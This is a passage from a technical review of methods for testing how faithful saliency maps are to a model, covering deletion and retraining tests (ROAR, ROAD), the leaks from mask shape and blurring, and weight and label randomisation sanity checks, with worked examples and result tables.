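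Whether a map was specific to one class made a bigger difference. GradCAM explains one chosen class, while a map of raw attention weights is the same for every class. To compare them fairly, Poolpol and colleagues also averaged the gradient methods' maps over all three classes, using absolute gradients. GradCAM's deletion area then rose from 0.336 to 0.475, which was worse than the 0.407 of last-layer attention weights and not far from the 0.512 of random order. Much of GradCAM's advantage had therefore come from explaining a single class.

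All these results come from one classifier with 57% accuracy. As Poolpol and colleagues argue, a faithful explanation should describe a weak model as accurately as a strong one, but the ranking of methods might still differ for a better classifier.

### Realistic replacements

Testers can make the images less strange by filling the gaps with something realistic. Some use inpainting software, which fills a gap to match the surrounding picture. ROAD, a related protocol, fills in the removed pixels from their neighbours and adds a little noise.

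Replacing a removed feature with a realistic value can hide the model's use of that feature. Suppose $f = x_1$, so the model ignores $x_2$, and suppose the two features are always equal in the data. At the point (1, 1), setting $x_1$ to 0 gives the input (0, 1), which never occurs in the data, but the score falls from 1 to 0, correctly showing that the model uses $x_1$. A realistic replacement for $x_1$, based on $x_2 = 1$, would also be 1, so the score would not change. The realistic test measures whether $x_1$ adds information that the rest of the input lacks. This is a reasonable thing to ask about the data, but it doesn't tell a tester which features the model used.

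Sarpong and Commey state that drawing the missing features from their overall distribution gives the same result as drawing them from their distribution given the visible features only if the features are independent. Neighbouring pixels are almost never independent.

Picard and colleagues found a similar conflict in practice. The replacements that removed the most information also pushed images furthest from the training distribution, and inpainting did not solve the problem. They propose a separate replacement for each model, an artificial image optimised so that the units in the network's second-to-last layer are all zero. It balanced removing information and staying close to the training distribution better than the existing replacements they compared it with. However, using a different replacement for each model makes it harder to compare a method's scores across models.

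### Models trained to accept missing features

Hase and colleagues change the model instead. During training, they add a second copy of each text that keeps a random 5% to 50% of the words and has the same label as the original, so the model learns to handle incomplete inputs. Test accuracy fell by only 0.7 percentage points on average over six datasets. With words missing, accuracy was up to 22.9 points higher than for ordinary models, and the differences between ways of removing words almost disappeared.

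The faithfulness scores changed as well. On BoolQ, a collection of yes-or-no questions about short passages, a random search looked for the words whose removal would lower the model's confidence most. Removing them lowered confidence by an average of 55.8 points for an ordinary model, but only 31.6 for a model trained on incomplete texts. Hase and colleagues take this as evidence that strange inputs had been inflating the scores, since a model not trained on such inputs is easier to push to an extreme answer. Some of the difference may arise because training on incomplete texts encourages a model to rely on more words, so that losing any few of them matters less.

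This training suits developers who plan for explanations from the start. A hospital that already has a classifier would have to replace it, and even entirely faithful maps of the new model might not explain the old one's decisions.

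## Removing the features and retraining the model

In a deletion test, a model's score may fall because the image has lost information or because the image now looks strange. Retraining is a way to separate these two causes. The tester removes the highest-ranked features from every training and test image, trains a new model on the altered training images and measures its accuracy on the altered test images. Since the new model was trained on images altered in the same way, their strangeness should not affect its accuracy, and any loss should come from the missing information.

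Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) introduced the retraining test ROAR (remove and retrain) in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. They found that several of the best-known explanation methods did no better than picking pixels at random. ROAR still has a good reputation. Sarpong and Commey call it "one of the more defensible faithfulness criteria", and *TIB* (2026) applies it to a model that matches images with text. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) reports that removing half the pixels by its own ranking cut accuracy after retraining to about 30%, lower than any rival method, and concludes that its method best identifies the features behind the model's decisions. That conclusion is about the original model, but ROAR tests only models retrained on the altered images.

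### The procedure

The tester does the following:

1. Train a model on the original images and compute a saliency map for every training and test image.
2. In each image, replace the highest-ranked 10% of the pixels with the average colour.
3. Train a new model with the same architecture, starting from random weights, on the altered training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images.
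5. Repeat with 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the pixels replaced.

An explanation method scores better when the retrained model's accuracy is lower. Hooker and colleagues trained five models for each condition, because training runs differ by chance, and included a random order and an edge detector as control rankings.

They first tried the test on artificial data with 16 features, only four of which were informative about the label:

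$$x_i = 0.1\,a_i z + d_i\,\eta + 0.1\,\epsilon_i$$

The label is 1 if $z$ is positive and 0 otherwise, $\eta$ is a disturbance shared by all the features, and $\epsilon_i$ is a small amount of additional noise. The coefficients $a_i$ and $d_i$ are the entries of two fixed vectors, $\mathbf{a}$ and $\mathbf{d}$, and only the first four entries of $\mathbf{a}$ are nonzero. Hooker and colleagues fitted a linear model by least squares and removed the features in the worst possible order, starting with the 12 uninformative ones. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, as it would for a good ranking, but with retraining it did not fall until all 12 were gone. They took this as evidence that the deletion test can make a terrible ranking look good and that retraining prevents this.

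However, the fitted model does use the 12 uninformative features. If the noise $\epsilon_i$ is independent for each feature, the least-squares weights are proportional to

$$\mathbf{a} - \frac{\mathbf{a}\cdot\mathbf{d}}{|\mathbf{d}|^2 + 0.01}\,\mathbf{d}$$

For the 12 features, the first term is zero but the second usually is not. These features contain the disturbance $\eta$ without the signal, so the fitted model uses them to subtract the disturbance from the four informative features. Removing them leaves the disturbance in place, and the model starts making mistakes. A retrained model can instead cancel the disturbance by comparing the four informative features with one another. The deletion test was therefore right that the fitted model relies on the 12 features, even though ROAR correctly showed that the data can be predicted without them.

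### Results on photographs

Hooker and colleagues then compared 18 ways of ranking pixels, using ResNet50 on ImageNet, Birdsnap (photographs of bird species) and Food 101 (photographs of dishes). They also ran the test in reverse, keeping the top pixels and removing the rest. Across both versions, they made 540 altered datasets and trained five networks on each, for a total of 2,700 networks.

With a random 90% of the pixels replaced, a retrained ImageNet network classified 63.53% of the test images correctly, compared with 0.5% for a network that had not been retrained. A network trained and tested on clean images classified 76.68% correctly. At this level of replacement, then, most of the drop in accuracy in an ordinary deletion test occurs because the network was not trained on images with missing pixels.

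The table gives retrained accuracy in percent after replacing the top 90% of pixels in each ranking.

| Ranking | ImageNet | Birdsnap | Food 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pixels replaced | 76.68 | 66.65 | 84.54 |
| Random | 63.53 | 38.12 | 68.37 |
| Edge detector | 65.94 | 44.33 | 69.58 |
| Gradient | 66.75 | 56.08 | 78.36 |
| Integrated gradients | 68.20 | 60.30 | 80.87 |
| Guided backpropagation | 70.38 | 59.76 | 75.69 |
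| SmoothGrad-Squared | 11.09 | 12.40 | 8.34 |
| VarGrad | 10.41 | 9.23 | 15.69 |

Like SmoothGrad, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad start from the gradients of many noisy copies of the image. SmoothGrad-Squared averages the squares of these gradients, and VarGrad takes their variance. Both did far better than random order on all three collections, while the three basic methods did worse than both random order and the edge detector. Hooker and colleagues say the basic methods did worse than random order at every level of removal, but in their own figures, guided backpropagation slightly beat random order on all three collections with 10% of the pixels replaced.

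The three basic methods did poorly partly because their rankings put pixels with large negative attributions last, as if they were the least important. When Hooker and colleagues squared the attributions, which ranks pixels by size regardless of sign, all three methods did slightly better than random order. The main finding therefore applies to signed maps, and users have a little more reason to trust the attributions if they look at absolute size.

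On Birdsnap, replacing the 90% of pixels that ordinary SmoothGrad ranked highest left the retrained model with an accuracy of 65.02%, almost the same as with clean photographs. Replacing a random 90% reduced accuracy to 38.12%. The pixels that SmoothGrad ranked lowest seem unlikely to contain so much more information about a bird than a random selection, so the arrangement of the replaced pixels may also have been informative.

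### When a correct map fails

The earlier model $f = x_1$ ignores $x_2$, even though the two features are always equal. A correct map gives all the credit to $x_1$. If a tester removes $x_1$ from the data and trains a new model, the new model uses $x_2$ and is just as accurate. The correct map gets the worst possible score because $x_2$ carries the same information as $x_1$.

A wrong map can even score higher than a correct one. Suppose the two labels are equally common, $x_1$ always matches the label, $x_2$ matches it 90% of the time, and the model uses only $x_2$.

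| Feature ranked first | Original model after its removal | Retrained model after its removal |
|---|---|---|
| $x_2$ (correct) | 50% | 100% |
| $x_1$ (wrong) | 90% | 90% |

The correct map scores better than the wrong one on the deletion test but worse on ROAR. ROAR could fail in the same way on the X-ray network that recognised hospitals. If a network diagnosed pneumonia from the metal token alone, an accurate map would highlight the token, but a network retrained without tokens could identify the hospital from other traces in the image.

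Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained model is not the one that produced the maps, but argue that if accuracy falls, the removed inputs were very likely informative to the original model too. This is plausible if networks with the same architecture learn to use roughly the same features, and Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, cite evidence that they tend to. The argument is useful to a developer choosing an explanation method for a whole family of networks, but much less so to a hospital checking one network for a shortcut, because the hospital wants to know whether that network learned something unusual.

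Later papers that use ROAR describe its scope more narrowly. *GANMEX* (2020) treats the score as an indicator of how well a method finds a dataset's key features. *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* (Madsen, Meade and colleagues, 2021) says that retraining can evaluate a model architecture but not a particular trained model.

### Recomputing the map after each round

Madsen and colleagues illustrate the problem of duplicate information with a short film review: "The movie is great. I really liked it." If a map ranks "great" first, removing that word still leaves "liked", which is enough for a retrained model to classify the review as positive. They propose Recursive ROAR, which removes a tenth of the words, retrains the model, computes new maps from it and removes the next tenth. Once "great" is gone, a faithful method should give "liked" a high attribution, so the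 next round would remove it.

They tested both versions on the artificial data with 16 features, ranking the features by the weights of a linear model. These weights describe exactly how the model uses its inputs, but ordinary ROAR scored this ranking below one that removes the four informative features first. When the weights were recomputed after each round, the two rankings gave identical results.

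Madsen and colleagues tested several explanation methods on eight text datasets with two kinds of language model. They scored each method by the area between its accuracy curve and that of random removal, as a percentage of the largest area possible. With one of them, RoBERTa, integrated gradients beat random removal on seven of the eight datasets. It scored 35.1% on film reviews and −27.9% on an artificial question-answering task, where the plain gradient scored 34.0%. The failure of integrated gradients on photographs therefore does not carry over to text, and the best method depends on both the task and the model.

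Recomputing the maps solves the problem of duplicates, but it moves the test further from the original model because each round explains a new one. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) avoids this by training one model from the start to accept texts with missing words, much as Hase and colleagues did. The tester can then recompute the maps and remove more words without changing the model.

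### Information in the shape of the holes

Suppose an image contains an object on either the left or the right, and the label gives the side. A good map highlights the object, so the tester replaces those pixels with grey. A retrained network can learn that grey on the left means "left". It then stays accurate without the object, so the map gets a bad score even though it correctly highlighted the object.

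Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) analysed this leak in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*. They used mutual information, written $I$, which measures how much one variable reveals about another. Let $C$ be the class, $M$ the mask that records which pixels are missing, and $x'$ the altered image. Then

$$I(x';C) = I(C;x'\mid M) + I(C;M) - I(C;M\mid x')$$

The left side limits the accuracy a retrained network can reach. The first term on the right is the information in the remaining pixel values, which is what the test should measure. The second term is the information in the shape of the mask. The last term can offset the second, but it is zero if the mask is visible in the altered image, as it is when every missing pixel has the same colour.

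To measure how much information about the class the masks contained, Rong and colleagues trained a network on the masks without any pixel values from the photographs. On CIFAR-10, the network reached almost 80% accuracy with masks from one version of integrated gradients with SmoothGrad, compared with about 85% for a network that saw the full photographs. A similar leak could explain SmoothGrad's strange result on Birdsnap, although nobody trained a network on those masks alone.

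The leak also affects text. If a map correctly marks "bad" as the reason for negative predictions, removing the words it marks as important deletes "bad" from negative reviews but may leave it in positive ones. A retrained model can then treat "bad" as a sign of a positive review. Madsen and colleagues argue that such leaks can make a map look less faithful than it is, but never more faithful.

### ROAD, a test without retraining

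Rong and colleagues proposed to hide the mask by filling the holes less conspicuously. Their method, ROAD (remove and debias), estimates each missing pixel from its eight neighbours:

$$x_{i,j} = \tfrac{1}{6}\,(\text{sum of the 4 direct neighbours}) + \tfrac{1}{12}\,(\text{sum of the 4 diagonal neighbours})$$

If some neighbours are missing too, the method solves the equations for all the missing pixels together. A little random noise then makes the filled pixels harder to recognise.

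The filled images are closer to the data the original network was trained on, so Rong and colleagues asked whether retraining was still necessary. They ranked eight explanation methods on CIFAR-10 with and without retraining and measured the correlation between the two rankings, where 1 means they are the same and 0 means they are unrelated.

| Rankings compared | Average colour | ROAD filling |
|---|---|---|
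| With and without retraining, most important pixels removed first | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| With and without retraining, least important pixels removed first | 0.09 | 0.94 |
| Most and least important first, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
| Most and least important first, without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |

ROAD leaves out retraining because retraining hardly changed the ranking. Testing one explanation method took 33 seconds with ROAD and 3,903 seconds with ROAR. Without retraining, the test uses the same model that the maps explain, so ROAD is a deletion test with a more careful replacement. Like other realistic replacements, this one can hide the model's use of a pixel.

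Changing the filling also changed which methods did well. In tests that removed the most important pixels first and retrained the model, SmoothGrad was the worst of the four methods based on integrated gradients when the removed pixels were filled with the average colour, and the best when they were filled using ROAD's method.

The improved consistency on CIFAR-10 did not fully carry over to Food 101. Rankings with and without retraining still had a correlation of 0.81. But without retraining, the correlation between rankings from removing the most important pixels first and rankings from removing the least important first fell from 0.32 with average colours to −0.03 with ROAD's filling. Rong and colleagues note that the methods' curves were often very close on Food 101, so small differences could reorder them, and that the two orders of removal may measure different abilities, such as finding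 relevant and irrelevant pixels.

### Blurring a map improves its score

Song, Cha and Seo (2026) used a two-pixel example in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* to prove that a map can get a better ROAR score while containing less information about the model.

Each of the two pixels is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the label always equals the first pixel. The explanation method gives the pixels attributions of (2, 1) for half of the models and (1, 2) for the other half. The tester removes the pixel with the higher attribution and retrains each model. In the first case, the label becomes impossible to predict, so retrained accuracy is 50%. In the second case, the first pixel remains and accuracy is 100%, which makes the average across all models 75%.

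Suppose we now process every map by adding its two attributions, which always gives 3, then assigning 3 to the first pixel and slightly less to the second. The processed map is the same for every model, so it contains no information about any of them. But the tester now always removes the first pixel, and average accuracy falls to 50%, so the processed map scores better on ROAR than the original.

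The argument rests on the data processing inequality, a theorem which states that processing a signal can't add information about its source. If $Z$ stands for the model and explanation method, $A$ for the map, $\tilde{A}$ for the processed map and $X$ for the image, then

$$I(Z;\tilde{A}\mid X) \le I(Z;A\mid X)$$

provided that the processing uses nothing except the map and perhaps some independent random numbers. Blurring a map meets this condition.

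The two-pixel example was constructed to show the effect, so Song and colleagues also looked for it in real images. They used CUB-200, a collection of bird photographs, to compare two control rankings, neither of which used the model. One removed scattered random pixels, and the other removed a single random rectangle of the same total area.

| Share of the image removed | Accuracy with random pixels | Accuracy with a random block |
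|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.6% | 65.9% |
| 50% | 71.0% | 28.2% |
| 90% | 62.0% | 5.3% |

Removing scattered pixels leaves enough of the surrounding image for a network to recognise a bird, while removing a large block may hide it completely. ROAR should therefore give better scores to maps whose important pixels form compact patches. Song and colleagues tested this by blurring maps with a Gaussian filter, using three image collections, nine kinds of map and three levels of removal. Blurring improved the average ROAR score in 76 of the 81 comparisons and the ROAD score in 78. A filter that replaces each value with the largest value nearby improved the ROAR score in 74 comparisons and the ROAD score in 76. Some of these improvements were small, and the results for GradCAM were inconclusive, probably because its maps are already coarse.

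Smoothness also predicted the scores of unprocessed maps. Across the explanation methods, it accounted for 82% to 95% of the variation in retrained accuracy, depending on the collection and the share of pixels removed. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2021) had found some evidence of this in *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information*. Their method scored slightly below GradCAM on CIFAR-10, and smoothing its maps closed the gap.

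The blurring results alone do not prove that ROAR is wrong. If a map consists of a correct pattern plus speckle, blurring can remove the speckle and bring the ranking closer to the truth without adding information, so the blurred map's better score could be accurate. The random blocks are stronger evidence against ROAR, because neither control ranking contained any information about the model, yet their scores differed by 43 percentage points at 50% removal.

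ROAD's filling does not remove this bias and may add to it. Adjacent pixels in CIFAR-10 images have a correlation of 0.89, so the filling can restore an isolated pixel quite accurately but not the middle of a large hole.

### How much of the original ranking survives

The success of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad is now hard to interpret. Hooker and colleagues noticed that both methods tended to remove whole objects, while the others removed more widely scattered pixels. On Birdsnap, with half the pixels removed, removing the pixels VarGrad chose lowered accuracy by 18 points more than removing random pixels. In the test on CUB-200, removing random blocks lowered accuracy by 43 points more than removing random pixels. The datasets and training procedures differ, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but the shape of the removed regions could plausibly account for all of VarGrad's lead.

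The reversed test supports the same conclusion. Keeping only the top 10% of pixels on ImageNet gave an accuracy of 71.03% for guided backpropagation, 70.38% for integrated gradients, 67.63% for the gradient, 63.25% for SmoothGrad-Squared and 53.38% for VarGrad. Keeping a random 10% gave 63.60%. Higher accuracy is better here, so the basic methods beat random selection and VarGrad did much worse than it. Hooker and colleagues set this test aside because it separated the methods less clearly. But if VarGrad's top pixels form compact patches, that would explain its result, because a small patch shows less of a photograph than the same number of scattered pixels.

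The ranking of the methods also changed with the image dataset. On CIFAR-10, Rong and colleagues retrained the model and filled removed pixels with the average colour, as in the original test, and found that plain integrated gradients ranked ahead of its VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared versions.

The poor result for the plain gradient has better support. Shah and colleagues ranked pixels by the size of the gradient, kept either the top or the bottom of the ranking, and retrained a network on each. For ResNets on CIFAR-10 and a ten-class version of ImageNet, when less than 40% of the pixels were kept, networks retrained on the bottom-ranked pixels were more accurate than those retrained on the top-ranked ones. They also trained networks on images with a handwritten digit in one half and a meaningless pattern in the other, with the halves assigned at random. Blanking out the pattern almost never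 changed a prediction, which shows that the networks relied on the digit, but their gradients highlighted both halves. When the digit was always in the top half, the gradients highlighted only the top. The gradient apparently marks places where a digit could appear in other images, as well as where it appears in this one. This second experiment does not depend on retraining. The evidence applies only to ordinary networks, because gradients did much better for networks trained to resist adversarial examples.

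ROAR has problems even on tabular data, where blurring is irrelevant. In *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)*, Park, Seo and colleagues (2024) tested explanation methods on simple models whose coefficients gave the ground truth. Methods that identified more of the truly most important features tended to get worse ROAR scores. The correlation between this overlap and the ROAR score was −0.63 on a credit dataset and −0.87 on synthetic data. Park and colleagues were promoting a rival test, which did much better in the same comparison, but their results still count against using ROAR alone to choose a method.

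For images, Song and colleagues recommend reporting the smoothness of the maps next to their ROAR scores. A control ranking of random patches as smooth as the maps under test would be more informative than one of scattered random pixels. A method that beat this control would at least be better than chance at choosing which regions to remove.

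## Randomising the model's weights and training labels

Deletion and retraining tests change the images, but a tester can also keep the image the same and change the model. If a saliency map shows what a network learned to use, destroying what the network learned should change the map.

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) built two tests on this idea in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. In one example, a network estimates a child's age from an X-ray of the bones. Guided backpropagation gave virtually the same map for the trained network as for one with the same architecture and random weights. A doctor might find either map convincing, although the random network has learned nothing about bones.

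### The two tests

The weight test has four steps:

1. Compute a saliency map for an image with the trained network.
2. Replace the weights of the layer nearest the output with random numbers and compute the map again.
3. Randomise the next layer down as well, and continue until the whole network is random.
4. Measure how similar each new map is to the original.

Adebayo and colleagues call this cascading randomisation. In a second version, they randomised one layer at a time and left the others as trained, which shows how much a map depends on each layer. They ran these tests on Inception v3, a large ImageNet classifier that they randomised in 17 stages, and on smaller networks trained on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion MNIST (pictures of clothing).

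In the label test, the tester shuffles the training labels, so that a picture of a 3 may be labelled 7, and trains a new network on them. Adebayo and colleagues trained theirs until it gave the assigned label for more than 95% of the training images. It could only do this by memorising, and on new images it did no better than guessing. They then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels. If a map stays the same when the network is trained on CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses, it can't have explained how the scans relate to the diagnoses.

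### Measuring the similarity of two maps

Both tests need a number for how much a map has changed. Adebayo and colleagues used four:

| Measure | What it compares |
|---|---|
| Rank correlation, signed | The order of the pixels from most negative to most positive |
| Rank correlation, absolute | The order of the pixels by size, ignoring the sign |
| SSIM (structural similarity index) | The averages, variances and covariance of small patches |
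| HOG correlation | The directions of the edges in each part of the map |

To check the scale, they compared random noise with the gradient maps of 50 ImageNet images. All four measures gave values within 0.002 of zero. Unrelated pictures therefore score near zero, but two maps of the same photograph may resemble each other simply because both contain traces of it.

### Which methods passed

The gradient and GradCAM passed because their maps changed when the weights were randomised. Guided backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, which multiplies a GradCAM map by a guided backpropagation map, failed on every architecture and dataset, however many layers were randomised. Both also failed when layers were randomised one at a time.

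However, whether GradCAM passes depends on the measure. For Inception v3, its SSIM values were among the highest, close to those of the two methods that failed. GradCAM maps are smooth blobs, and two blobs may have a high SSIM even when they highlight somewhat different places.

Results for integrated gradients and gradient times input depended on the similarity measure. Their maps of one photograph still showed the bird's outline after several stages of randomisation, and the absolute rank correlation, SSIM and HOG correlation all reflected this similarity. But the signed rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised.

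The label test gave similar results. The gradient and SmoothGrad maps changed substantially, and the GradCAM maps became more disconnected. The guided backpropagation maps changed visibly but still gave positive attributions to most of the digit. Integrated gradients and gradient times input changed many signs while keeping the digit's shape. Adebayo and colleagues warn that an analyst could mistake these maps for legitimate ones.

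### Why the sign decides the result

Gradient times input is zero wherever the pixel is zero, whatever the weights are. If 80% of an image's pixels are black, with value 0, then two networks with completely unrelated gradients will produce maps that are both zero at those pixels.

If we ignore signs, the white pixels take the top fifth of the ranking in both maps. The order within that fifth is unrelated, but this hardly matters. The absolute rank correlation is

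$$\frac{p(1-p)/4}{p(1-p)/4 + p^3/12} \approx 0.98 \quad\text{for } p = 0.2,$$

where $p$ is the share of white pixels. If we keep the signs, about half the white pixels move to the bottom of each ranking, and a pixel's place in one map tells us nothing about its place in the other. The signed rank correlation is zero.

So the same pair of maps can look almost identical or entirely unrelated. Adebayo and colleagues confirmed the effect by multiplying a fixed image by random vectors and found that the image dominated the result. Sundararajan and Taly objected in 2018 that integrated gradients, which Sundararajan helped invent, passes if the tester keeps the signs. They are right about the signed values, but many users see a heatmap of absolute values and could not tell a trained network from a random one by looking at it.

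### Maps that resemble edge detectors

An edge detector marks sharp changes in brightness without using a model. Adebayo and colleagues found that its output closely resembled some saliency maps, especially those from guided backpropagation and its variants. The edges can also outline the labelled object, so a viewer may mistake them for the reasons behind the prediction.

"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" traces some of the resemblance between saliency maps and the output of an edge detector to the convolutional architecture. In its example, a one-layer network slides a small filter over the image, applies a ReLU at each position and adds up the results. The gradient at a pixel is the sum of the filter weights that connect it to active units. In an area of uniform colour, neighbouring units are either all active or all inactive, so the gradient is the same throughout. At an edge, some units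 are active and others aren't, so the gradient changes.

A one-dimensional example shows this. Take a row of pixels with the values 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, which continues in the same way on both sides, and a filter that computes

$$\text{ReLU}(x_{i-1} + x_i - 3x_{i+1}).$$

In the bright area the sum is −1 and in the dark area it is 0, so those units are inactive. Only the two units next to the edge are active, with values 2 and 1. The gradient of the total score with respect to the six pixels is 0, 1, 2, −2, −3, 0. The saliency map therefore marks the edge even though the filter was never trained.

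The gradient is correct here, because this network responds only near the edge. A random convolutional network also has sensitivities, and some of them may match those of a trained network. Adebayo and colleagues accept that a map which ignores the weights might reveal something about the architecture, but they advise using such a map only for tasks where knowledge of the architecture is enough, which excludes finding a mistake that the network learned from its data.

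### How guided backpropagation recovers the image

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) mathematically explained the failure of guided backpropagation in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*. They showed that the method partly reconstructs the input image when the weights are random.

A simplified calculation shows how. Let $x$ be a patch of the image, and let the network apply $N$ random filters $w_i$ to it and combine the results with random output weights $v_i$:

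$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} v_i\,\text{ReLU}(w_i\cdot x)$$

The ordinary gradient and guided backpropagation differ only in how they treat negative values of $v_i$:

$$\text{gradient} = \sum_i v_i\,\mathbf{1}[w_i\cdot x>0]\,w_i, \qquad \text{guided} = \sum_i \max(v_i,0)\,\mathbf{1}[w_i\cdot x>0]\,w_i$$

A filter is active only if it points roughly in the same direction as the patch, so the average of the active filters looks like the patch. In the ordinary gradient, positive and negative values of $v_i$ cancel on average, and the expected result is zero. Guided backpropagation discards the negative values, so nothing cancels. If all the weights come from a standard normal distribution, the expected result is

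$$\frac{N}{2\pi}\,\frac{x}{|x|},$$

which is the patch itself, rescaled. This part grows in proportion to $N$, while the random noise around it grows only with $\sqrt{N}$, so a layer with more filters gives a clearer picture.

The recovery is partial because each filter covers only a small part of the image, and dividing by $|x|$ removes information about each patch's strength. Choosing another class also hardly changes the picture. The output weights $v_i$ differ between classes, but their positive parts have the same average, so the expected picture is the same.

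### Why some methods ignore the later layers

Another theory concerns methods that pass a score down through the network using only non-negative numbers. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020) proved in *When Explanations Lie* that a long product of non-negative matrices approaches a rank-one matrix under mild conditions. All the columns of a rank-one matrix point in the same direction, so the result has the same pattern whatever signal enters at the top.

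Four identical layers with two units each are enough to show the effect:

$$M = \begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix},\qquad M^2 = \begin{pmatrix}5&4\\4&5\end{pmatrix},\qquad M^4 = \begin{pmatrix}41&40\\40&41\end{pmatrix}$$

To explain class A, the method starts with the signal (1, 0) and ends with the first column, (41, 40). To explain class B, it starts with (0, 1) and ends with (40, 41). The cosine similarity of the two explanations is 0.80 after one layer and 0.9997 after four. A heatmap shows only relative sizes, so the two classes would get almost the same picture.

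The same calculation explains the result of randomising the top layers. Those layers determine the signal that enters the lower ones, but almost any positive signal produces the same pattern once it passes through enough non-negative matrices. Only the small difference between the two units still contains information about the class. In this example, each layer triples the part of the signal that the units share and leaves the difference between them unchanged, so after four layers the shared part is 81 times its original size.

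The theorem applies directly to the versions of LRP that use only positive weights. Guided backpropagation removes negative signals but keeps negative weights, so its matrices can have negative entries, and the image-recovery argument explains its failure better. In Sixt and colleagues' experiments, several methods of both kinds produced explanations that didn't depend on the parameters of later layers. DeepLIFT, which compares each unit's activity with its activity on a reference input, produced explanations that did depend on them.

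This is a serious fault in an explanation of a classification, because the last layers turn detected shapes into a class score. A map that doesn't depend on those layers may show which shapes the early layers detect, but not which of those shapes raised the score for "pneumonia".

### Does the choice of task explain the failure?

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that guided backpropagation may have failed the test because of the images used. An MNIST image contains one digit on a black background. A correct map for the trained network should highlight the digit. Because the image contains nothing else, a random network may well respond to the digit too, and correct maps for the two networks could then look alike.

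They express this as a causal graph with four variables. The task $T$ affects the model $M$, because training depends on the task, and it affects the image $X$, because testers take images from the same task. The model and the image both affect the saliency map $S$:

$$T \to M, \qquad T \to X, \qquad M \to S, \qquad X \to S$$

The model and the map are therefore connected by a second path, which runs back from $M$ to $T$ and then through $X$ to $S$. Yona and Greenfeld treat the task as a confounder, a common cause that can distort the apparent effect of one variable on another. They correct for it by comparing the maps within each task and averaging over tasks:

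$$\Lambda(x) = \sum_t \big(S(x;M_t) - S(x;M')\big)\,\Pr(T=t\mid X=x)$$

Here $M_t$ is a network trained on task $t$ and $M'$ is a random network. If every task has a single central object, this is the original test.

They then designed tasks on which a trained network should attend to something that a random network would not single out:

- They deleted the bottom half of half the MNIST digits and trained a network to tell whole digits from cut ones.
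- They added a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing to each digit, and trained one network to name the addition and another to name the digit. Both reached 99% accuracy.
- They put two small ImageNet photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, in random order. Only one of the two groups of objects determined the label. The network reached an accuracy of about 77%.

Guided backpropagation gave visibly different maps for trained and random networks on all of these tasks. In the espresso example, the random network's map covered both photographs, while the trained network's map covered only the espresso. The plain gradient did equally well, so these tests give no reason to prefer either method.

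The results refute the general claim that guided backpropagation is independent of the model. Calling the task a "confounder" is less convincing, because Adebayo and colleagues gave both networks the same image from the same task, so the task could not differ between the two maps they compared. They generalised from a narrow set of tasks, a problem that Yona and Greenfeld also describe as selection bias.

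Yona and Greenfeld's examples don't show that guided backpropagation is reliable on ordinary photographs. If it produces the same map of a bird for a trained and a random network, that map is no evidence of what the trained network learned about birds, even if the method works on other images. Yona and Greenfeld judged their example maps by eye, and their trained and random networks differed in the early layers as well as the late ones, so their results are compatible with the theory that such methods lose information from the late layers.

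They conclude that the test is sound as a minimum requirement but may be too weak to separate good methods from bad ones. They suggest choosing a method by using artificial tasks where the designer knows what information the network must use.

### Noise gets the best score

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, criticise using the test to rank methods. Several of them had helped to develop LRP, which often does badly on the test. Their first objection is that a map of pure noise gets an almost perfect score.

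For two patches $A$ and $B$ taken from the same place in two maps, SSIM is the product of two factors. The first compares the patches' averages and is 1 when they are equal. The second is

$$\frac{2\,\text{cov}(A,B) + c}{\text{var}(A) + \text{var}(B) + c},$$

where cov is the covariance of the two patches, var is the variance of each, and $c$ is a small constant. Binder and colleagues proved that if the averages are fixed and the covariance can't be negative, the expected size of SSIM is smallest when the covariance is zero. Independent noise has exactly this property.

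Suppose the two patches have equal averages, each has a variance of 0.05, and $c$ is 0.0009, a usual value for maps scaled from 0 to 1. A method whose maps keep a correlation of 0.8 after randomisation has an SSIM of 0.80. A method that draws fresh noise each time has an SSIM of about 0.01. The test would rank the noise method far higher, although its maps contain no information about either network.

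Other measures have the same problem. Binder and colleagues proved similar results for rank correlation and for the average squared difference between maps. With their scaling, the average squared difference between two unrelated noise maps with averages near zero is about 2, and the plain gradient and integrated gradients came close to that value. Gradients in deep ReLU networks are known to resemble noise, so these methods may score well partly because their maps are erratic.

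This objection makes a pass less convincing. When a gradient map changes completely, a tester can't tell from the score whether the method tracked the change in the network or produced another noisy picture. Guided backpropagation's result is still a failure, because noise can make a map look more sensitive to the weights than it is but can't explain why a map stays the same.

### What remains after the top layers are random

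Binder and colleagues also argue that a correct map should keep some of its pattern when only the top layers are random. They write the network as

$$f(x) = g(\phi(x)),$$

where $\phi$ is the intact lower part and $g$ the randomised upper part. If $\phi$ doesn't respond to a pixel, no choice of $g$ can make the whole network respond to it. A correct map must therefore give that pixel no credit either before or after randomisation.

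They illustrated this with VGG-16, an image classifier, by randomising every layer above the twelfth. LRP maps still highlighted a fish's outline and the fingers holding it, and assigned little relevance to the surface of a lake. Maps of the activity at the twelfth layer, computed without the upper layers, showed a similar pattern.

Some architectures also let information bypass the randomised weights. A ResNet has skip connections, which carry a layer's input around the layer and add it to the output. Near a given image, such a network can be approximated as

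$$f(x) \approx A(x;\theta_R) + B(x),$$

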